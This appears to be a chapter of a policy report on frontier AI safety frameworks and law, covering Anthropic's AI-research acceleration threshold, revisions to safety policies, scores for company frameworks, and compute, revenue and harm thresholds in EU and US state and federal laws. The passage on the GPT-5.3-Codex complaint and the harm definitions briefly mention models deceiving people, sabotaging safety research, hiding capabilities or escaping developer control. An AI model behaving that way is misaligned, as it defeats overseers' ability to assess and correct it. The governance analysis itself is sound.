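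This threshold has been hard to define. In July 2026 Anthropic addressed the possibility that other sources of progress might decline. For example, progress that used to be ninefold a year might now be only threefold without AI, but still ninefold with it. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress, by fitting two years of threefold progress into one, but progress would be no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the gains from AI might just continue to offset the slowdown. It wants the threshold to identify the start of a runaway process in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

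Anthropic came close to the threshold in its next Risk Report. In the public version, it reported that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

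METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In a separate investigation inside the company, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to establish whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, and Anthropic's duties depend on the difference.

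Outsiders have even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which the company said was to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, concludes from the public part that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

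Crossing this threshold would require Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report it heavily redacts. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would have to delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

### Revising a threshold as models approach it

That duty to delay is the remaining part of a broader promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did, though Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry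 should do.

Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while others continue with weak protections, the careless companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also judged that listing the exact safeguards for future capabilities had been too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe.

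Several of Anthropic's remaining commitments therefore depend on what its rivals do. If every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay its models. Anthropic also need not delay when competitors are close behind and careless, the case that prompted the rewrite, though it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

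In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found the change defensible, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. GovAI welcomed the new Risk Reports, though these still depend mostly on what the company reports about itself. It worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

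OpenAI had already made its own allowance for rivals in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, since a safeguard on one model achieves less if people can get the same help from another. But one company's decision to relax its safeguards can give others grounds to do the same. If company A relaxes its safeguards because of B's release, C can cite both of them, and no company has to abandon its written policy.

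According to its changelog, Anthropic has both strengthened and loosened its policy. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024, another for help to state weapons programmes in 2025, and the trust's power to call for outside reviews in April 2026. But in 2024 it also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own should prompt further study rather than stronger safeguards. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that reached the current one. It also once completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that the delay had improved the results. That may well be true, but a company that can change its own deadlines can always find a reason like this to extend them.

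Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the companies' safety documents, expects this to continue. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their wording misses. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count, because the point of deciding in advance was to stop them from talking themselves out of it later.

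Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. The change to the AI research threshold was the July clarification, which the company made when its estimate of the speed-up was close to two. On the stated facts, the clarification removed one way of crossing the threshold but did not raise the required speed, and METR still considered a crossing plausible under the new wording. The weapons threshold now covers only models that replace scarce expertise, and Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes to a new weapon.

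OpenAI has added safeguards that do not depend on a capability threshold. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company confines the model to sealed computing environments. When employees start to use the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Before public release, the company adds protection against large-scale misuse. Because these safeguards depend on the stage a model has reached, OpenAI does not have to prove a dangerous capability before they begin, and a capability threshold can then determine how strict they should be.

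### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a reason and a suggested improvement for each score.

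Under the criteria, a company first sets the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable level of protection that must be in place if the model reaches that score. If the company cannot provide that protection, it must stop. It also has to explain why this pairing keeps the remaining risk below the accepted maximum.

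Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Best practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
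| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow practices from other industries. Only Anthropic described a position like a chief risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Scientific uncertainty about AI is a better excuse for the low scores in risk analysis, where even the companies' best practices combined scored only 39 per cent, than for these omissions in governance. No company scored above 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

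The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the subjectivity of scoring. They also took their benchmark from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of them. Readers who do not think AI companies should resemble nuclear operators will give the absolute scores less weight. The comparison between companies depends less on the choice of benchmark, because each practice counted in the 54 per cent already appeared in at least one developer's framework.

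For a regulator, the wording matters as much as the scores. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". They tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Legislators were already using the frameworks to hold companies to account, but the researchers concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for a company's own planning.

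### From promise to legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their own capability thresholds, and then to follow it. The state does not set the thresholds, so each developer decides, for example, how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The law covers models that a company uses only internally as well as those it releases. The SaferAI researchers report that fines can reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

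In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories define tiers of risk for their own models and submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. The framework has to meet criteria in the code, so a European official can object that it leaves something out. California, by contrast, mainly holds developers to the text they publish. Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly outside audits from 2028.

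These laws do not make every safety promise enforceable. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI still bases its approach on the older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The older framework can define catastrophic risk differently from the law and, as OpenAI notes, does not depend on the compute thresholds in legislation.

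Companies have good reasons to keep a policy for staff separate from their legal filing. Legal definitions may not suit a company's scientists, and the policy can change faster than the filing. But the split also lets a company put its most ambitious promises in the document that regulators are less likely to enforce. Readers now have to compare both documents to find out what a developer must do at a given threshold.

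### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In an early test of the California law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety document at the time, calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had put in the High category for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the company appeared to have released it without those safeguards. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance, so the group concluded that OpenAI had violated the law.

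OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework, saying that a model needed the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. Fortune also reports that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the model's safety report.

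This reply is plausible as an account of what OpenAI intended, because a model that can find security flaws but soon loses track of its task is less likely to go rogue than one that can work alone for days. The reply is less convincing as a defence under a law about published promises. Outsiders could read only the framework's wording before the release, since the clarification came out with the model. If a developer can decide what its framework requires at the time of a release, the duty to follow the framework will rarely stop that release.

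The facts about autonomy are also complicated. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A user can steer the model during such a task, so this description does not prove long-range autonomy. But a regulator applying OpenAI's reading would have to decide, probably with OpenAI's help, when a long-running task that a user can steer counts as long-range autonomy.

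OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway. This raises a further difficulty about when the legal duty begins. If it begins when a company takes this precaution, the company has a reason to wait for proof next time. But if it begins only with proof, a company can announce that it is treating a model as dangerous without being bound to do everything its framework prescribes for a dangerous model. A company can avoid this by stating in its framework that precautionary treatment triggers the same safeguards as a confirmed crossing, but it would then take on more legal risk than a company whose framework doesn't address the question.

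### Whether enforcement rewards vagueness

The complaint illustrates a general objection to laws like SB 53, which is that if the state fines companies for breaking promises but not for making vague ones, lawyers will advise them to promise less. Suppose that one company promises to halt deployment if novices with its model succeed twice as often as novices without it, and another promises to take appropriate measures if its model gives significant help. A regulator can tell when the first company has broken its promise, but the second company can defend almost anything it does.

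The evidence supports part of this objection. OpenAI relied on ambiguous wording to answer the Midas Project, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal commitments in separate documents. But SB 53 cannot have caused most of the vagueness. Before the law took effect, the SaferAI researchers had already found it throughout the twelve frameworks, which companies wrote voluntarily after the Seoul summit. Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests in 2024, and it attributed its February 2026 rewrite to competition, not to the California law. That rewrite came less than two months after the law took effect, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

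The size of the fine also limits the incentive. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company would be unlikely to redesign its safety policy to avoid a fine that small. It might redesign the policy to avoid a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules, especially if customers, investors or courts in other cases would rely on the finding. However, a low fine also gives a developer little reason to delay a profitable release.

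*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Scott Singer and co-authors, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence in a field that changes too fast for detailed rules. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

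This account partly answers the objection. If the law mainly produces information, a framework can be useful even when it contains few legally enforceable promises. Regulators can compare it with other companies' frameworks, ask why a test is missing and use the answers to write better rules later. But they can check whether a company followed its framework only if the framework specifies which tests the company will run and which safeguards it will apply at which results. Nobody can verify a promise to respond appropriately to a significant risk. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the important choices California still has to make, and argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

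The list of contributors also shows how few people have this expertise, and the state and the companies are evidently recruiting from the same small group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works for the California Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses that these moves came after the work, and they do not show that anyone slanted the advice.

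California could make vagueness less advantageous to developers by requiring a minimum of detail. A rule might, for example, require each developer to state what evidence would show that a model had crossed each threshold, who would decide, and which safeguard would follow. The European code already does this in part, since its signatories must meet stated criteria. The combined score of 54 per cent in the SaferAI study suggests that such a rule could require considerably more than most companies now provide, even if it required only what at least one developer has already put in writing.

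Courts could also give companies a reason to write precisely by interpreting unclear promises in safety frameworks against their drafters, as they often do with ambiguous clauses in contracts. Under that approach, OpenAI would have carried the risk of its own unclear sentence. If courts instead accepted any reasonable reading that the company preferred, companies would benefit from ambiguity. Auditors in Illinois will face the same choice from 2028, because they must decide what a framework required before they can check whether the developer followed it.

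## How laws turn capability into a number

Before a court or an auditor can decide whether a developer followed its safety framework, someone has to establish that the law covers the developer. Legislators mostly defined coverage by quantities that a lawyer can look up or estimate, such as the number of operations used in training or the previous year's revenue, rather than leaving judges to decide which models are "dangerously capable."

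Compute thresholds determine which models a law covers, revenue thresholds determine which firms, and harm figures, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, determine which risks a covered firm has to manage. Nobody has to show that a model could kill 50 people before the duties begin. The law applies to a model above the compute threshold even if it is harmless, and usually doesn't apply to dangerous models below it.

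EU law treats the compute figure as evidence of a model's capability, and a developer can contest that evidence. The American laws make the figure part of the legal definition, so evidence about capability does not affect whether they apply.

### The European presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, places a general-purpose model in the strictest category if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The second is that the European Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, which it can do on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

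The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but Article 51 does not name a benchmark or a pass mark, so the capability test is hard to apply on its own. The article therefore presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission does not have to test anything first, so the burden of proof is on the developer, which has the model and the test results.

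In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on how to contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Center for Data Innovation describes this as showing that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones. A company that spent heavily on a mediocre model could therefore make this case, but excellent filters apparently wouldn't help a company with an excellent model, because filters limit what users can get from a model without changing its capabilities.

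The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. The list in Springlex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission can also estimate from cost, time or energy use. These criteria again mostly measure size, but designation still lets the Commission reach a small model that turns out to be unusually capable, which no American law in this section allows.

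Under the Act, all makers of general-purpose models have duties such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training material, according to the copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025). Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. The guidelines describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the EU market significantly, but they set no threshold in deaths or euros. The Code of Practice narrows the subject to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

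### The American definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls this the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's SB 1047 used the same figure when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The version the legislature passed covered a model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

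The cost condition would have loosened the law over time without any vote. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when the law took effect and the price of computing then fell by half, the same training run would cost $50 million and the law would no longer cover it. A developer would have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The bill priced computation at average market rates for cloud computing when training began, so it could also have covered one developer but not another that trained an equally large model later, when prices were lower.

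SB 53, which became law in September 2025, dropped the training-cost condition. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. Because a foundation model must be general-purpose, a specialised program for designing molecules would fall outside the law however much computation was used to train it.

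The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, before anybody can know what the finished model will do.

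The laws are less clear about what happens when someone else modifies the model. Suppose Alder, the invented company, publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a five-person firm fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The total is above the threshold. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so the small firm probably isn't one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) refers more loosely to a person who trains a frontier model using enough computing power, which leaves more room for dispute. SB 1047 would have settled the matter with its threshold for fine-tuning.

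New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally defined a large developer by its spending on computing. The developer had to have trained at least one frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) replaced this test with California's revenue threshold (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

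The three states now define a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk almost word for word the same way. The duties they impose on developers differ more. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" matters such as thresholds and cybersecurity. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives a regulator slightly better grounds to object to a vague document. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

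In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill keeps the 10^26 figure and sorts developers into tiers by size. In August, one of its sponsors was pressing for a committee session to amend it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

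The table leaves out Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, neither of which has any legal force.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Compute line | Money line | Harm line | Main duties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Above 10^25 (presumption) | None | No figure; "systemic risk" | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Show that the model's capabilities do not pose systemic risk |
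| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, for the fuller duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents in 15 days | Follow an approved federal rule on incident reporting instead |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | As California, plus registration; report incidents in 72 hours | Same federal route, with copies to the state; academic research at New York universities is exempt |
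| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Registration and 72-hour reports; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Follow an approved federal rule, which must also require audits |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill; not on the House floor by mid-September | Above 10^26 | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Same figures, with a wider list of causes | Reports for all; framework and audit for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | None for a single developer; officials may raise the thresholds |

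### A model between the two lines

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction by multiplying and adding with every parameter, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

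Suppose that Alder trains a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

This estimate is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. The rule is approximate, but the error would have to be very large to change either result. For a model at 9.5 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, a small error could change the result, so Alder would want exact records of every training run.

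In the EU, the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Alder has to evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model. It also has to meet the ordinary duties on copyright and training data. Alder can instead try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the leading models have moved far ahead since it trained this one.

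In California, New York and Illinois, Alder has no obligations under the frontier laws for this model. Its revenue does not matter, because the revenue thresholds apply only to companies that count as frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the model either. California encourages developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it.

One exception applies if Alder has also trained a larger model that makes it a frontier developer. California's whistleblower protections cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models, not just its frontier models. Alder therefore could not punish a safety employee for telling the authorities about such a risk from the smaller model, though its published framework need not mention that model.

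Now suppose Alder trains the same design on 45 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue last year was $600 million, and it has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. California would require it to publish and follow a framework, release a report summarising its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. From January, New York would require much the same, and Alder would also have to file a statement naming its main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois would require a similar statement in 2027, then a framework and an audit a year later. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Alder would fall in the middle of its three tiers, which requires a framework and a yearly audit.

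### Which firms the money lines select

Lawmakers use revenue mainly to spare small firms, and SB 53's findings state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The state laws count the combined revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a large group cannot avoid the threshold by putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

In California and New York, the revenue threshold determines which developers can be fined as well as which duties they have. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But both laws set fines for breaking these duties only for *large* frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid a serious incident would break the law without facing a fine under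 the section on penalties. The FRONTIER Act would fine any frontier developer.

The choice of financial measure changes which companies the laws cover. A research laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and earns $20 million a year is not a large frontier developer in California. It would have been a large developer under New York's original test, which counted spending on computing, if at least $100 million of the money went on training frontier models. It would also be large under the FRONTIER Act, which requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months.

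A bank with $40 billion in revenue that trained one frontier model and spent $300 million on AI in those three years would get the opposite result. California would treat it as a large frontier developer, but the FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier because it had spent less than $1 billion.

A laboratory with $8 billion in spending and no sales would escape the fuller duties under both laws. The FRONTIER Act applies those duties only to developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. This looks like a flaw in a law about catastrophic risk, because a company that develops a powerful model for its own research and sells nothing could be the kind that outsiders know least about. The act would still require it to report critical incidents, but not to write a safety framework or hire an auditor.

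### What the harm figures count

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

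In the terms of Koessler and colleagues, this is half of a risk threshold, because it gives the size of the harm but not the probability. A developer in California therefore has to decide for itself when a risk is "foreseeable and material". The figures mainly define which risks its framework covers, and the company sets its own capability thresholds for those risks, as the previous section explained.

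Because the laws require a single incident, they leave out harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model to commit 5,000 separate thefts of $1 million each, the damage would total $5 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. A prosecutor might argue that a coordinated campaign was one incident, and the laws do not settle that question. The laws also exclude financial panics, because a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The Center for Data Innovation points out that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data fall under other laws, which generally depend on how people use a system, not on how much computation went into it.

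For the remaining harms, the statutes set a lower threshold than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A poison attack that seriously injured 51 people would meet it. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons concerns attacks at least as harmful as COVID-19. A company's framework could therefore deal thoroughly with pandemics and still omit risks that the statutes cover.

The laws also set the baseline for comparing a model with existing sources of information. They exclude the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". Alder can therefore exclude the risk of its model repeating a recipe from a textbook, but not a recipe available only from a rival's chatbot. This prevents risk creep for this purpose, because a new model's contribution to risk does not shrink when other models already provide the same information.

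The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available". Under the state laws, a developer could argue that patient, elementary coaching is not expert-level, even if it is what a novice needs most. The argument under the bill would instead be about whether the novice could have found the same help elsewhere.

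The bill would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents. In the three states, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the parameters that make it work) or a loss of control of the model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The federal bill has no such condition, so a developer would have to report the theft itself, while there was still time to prevent harm.

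### Three tiers and a power to halt

The FRONTIER Act adds duties as a developer grows. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, must also hire an independent verification organisation that holds a federal licence.

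An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the verification organisation assesses, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verification organisation has access to material that the public cannot see. Its assessments would partly solve the problem that vague promises are easy to keep. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would also write minimum requirements for frameworks that large developers would legally have to meet.

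The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how probable and how large each is. This is closer to a true risk threshold than anything in the state laws, and like any such threshold, it depends on inputs that are hard to estimate. Unlike a fixed limit, it could let a very useful model pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Most of the claims about a model's benefits will come from the company that expects to sell it.

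The bill's only power to stop a model applies regardless of the developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in court. The compute threshold determines which models the Secretary can suspend, but suspending one also requires evidence of danger.

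The bill's fines are heavier than California's. Breaching the reporting or framework duties would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a 100-day breach could cost $100 million. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing their own obligations on the same subjects, and the sponsors' summary names all three state laws as targets.

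### Where the numbers came from

The figure of 10^26 appeared as an example in the appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023 and as law in Biden's order three months later. No model on the market had reached it, so the American threshold began as a guess about the next generation of models. The Center for Data Innovation identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to reach it. The EU's threshold also dates from 2023, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It is ten times lower, and GPT-4 was already above it.

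Research gives some support for having a compute threshold but little for setting it at a particular power of ten. The link between training compute and capability is a reason to examine the largest models more closely, but it does not show that anything changes at 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also describes occasional surprising leaps in capability, which make it harder to predict where a dangerous ability will appear. The article therefore defends thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating them. The Center for Data Innovation is blunter and finds "no strong technical basis" for the legal definitions.

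The other figures have even less justification. SB 53's findings include no calculation for $500 million in revenue, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Later legislators still had a practical reason to copy the numbers, since a developer that operates in every state would rather apply one test than four. California's law also directs officials to align its definitions with federal ones where that suits the law's purposes. The agreement between the American texts is therefore evidence that legislatures coordinated, not that they each found the right level independently.

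If the numbers are largely set by convention, it matters who can change them. The European Commission can itself amend the EU's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

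In California's instructions to the department, "frontier" means the leading models, not every dangerous one. The department must consider how to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

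The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking advances in efficiency into account. But the Under Secretary may only increase the thresholds. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could publish a finding that the threshold was too high, but would then have to ask Congress to lower it.

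## Why training compute and capability drift apart

Some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used less compute than this to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that many of them had used considerably less. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

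Anthropic said "most", which leaves room for exceptions, and in the same discussion a commenter named Vladimir Nesov guessed that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders have to guess because AI companies usually keep these figures from their competitors, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that four days before the disclosure, Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. Anthropic's figure and Sacks's may both be right for different models, but the disagreement suggests that even well-connected outsiders cannot tell which models the American laws cover.

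Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

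C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

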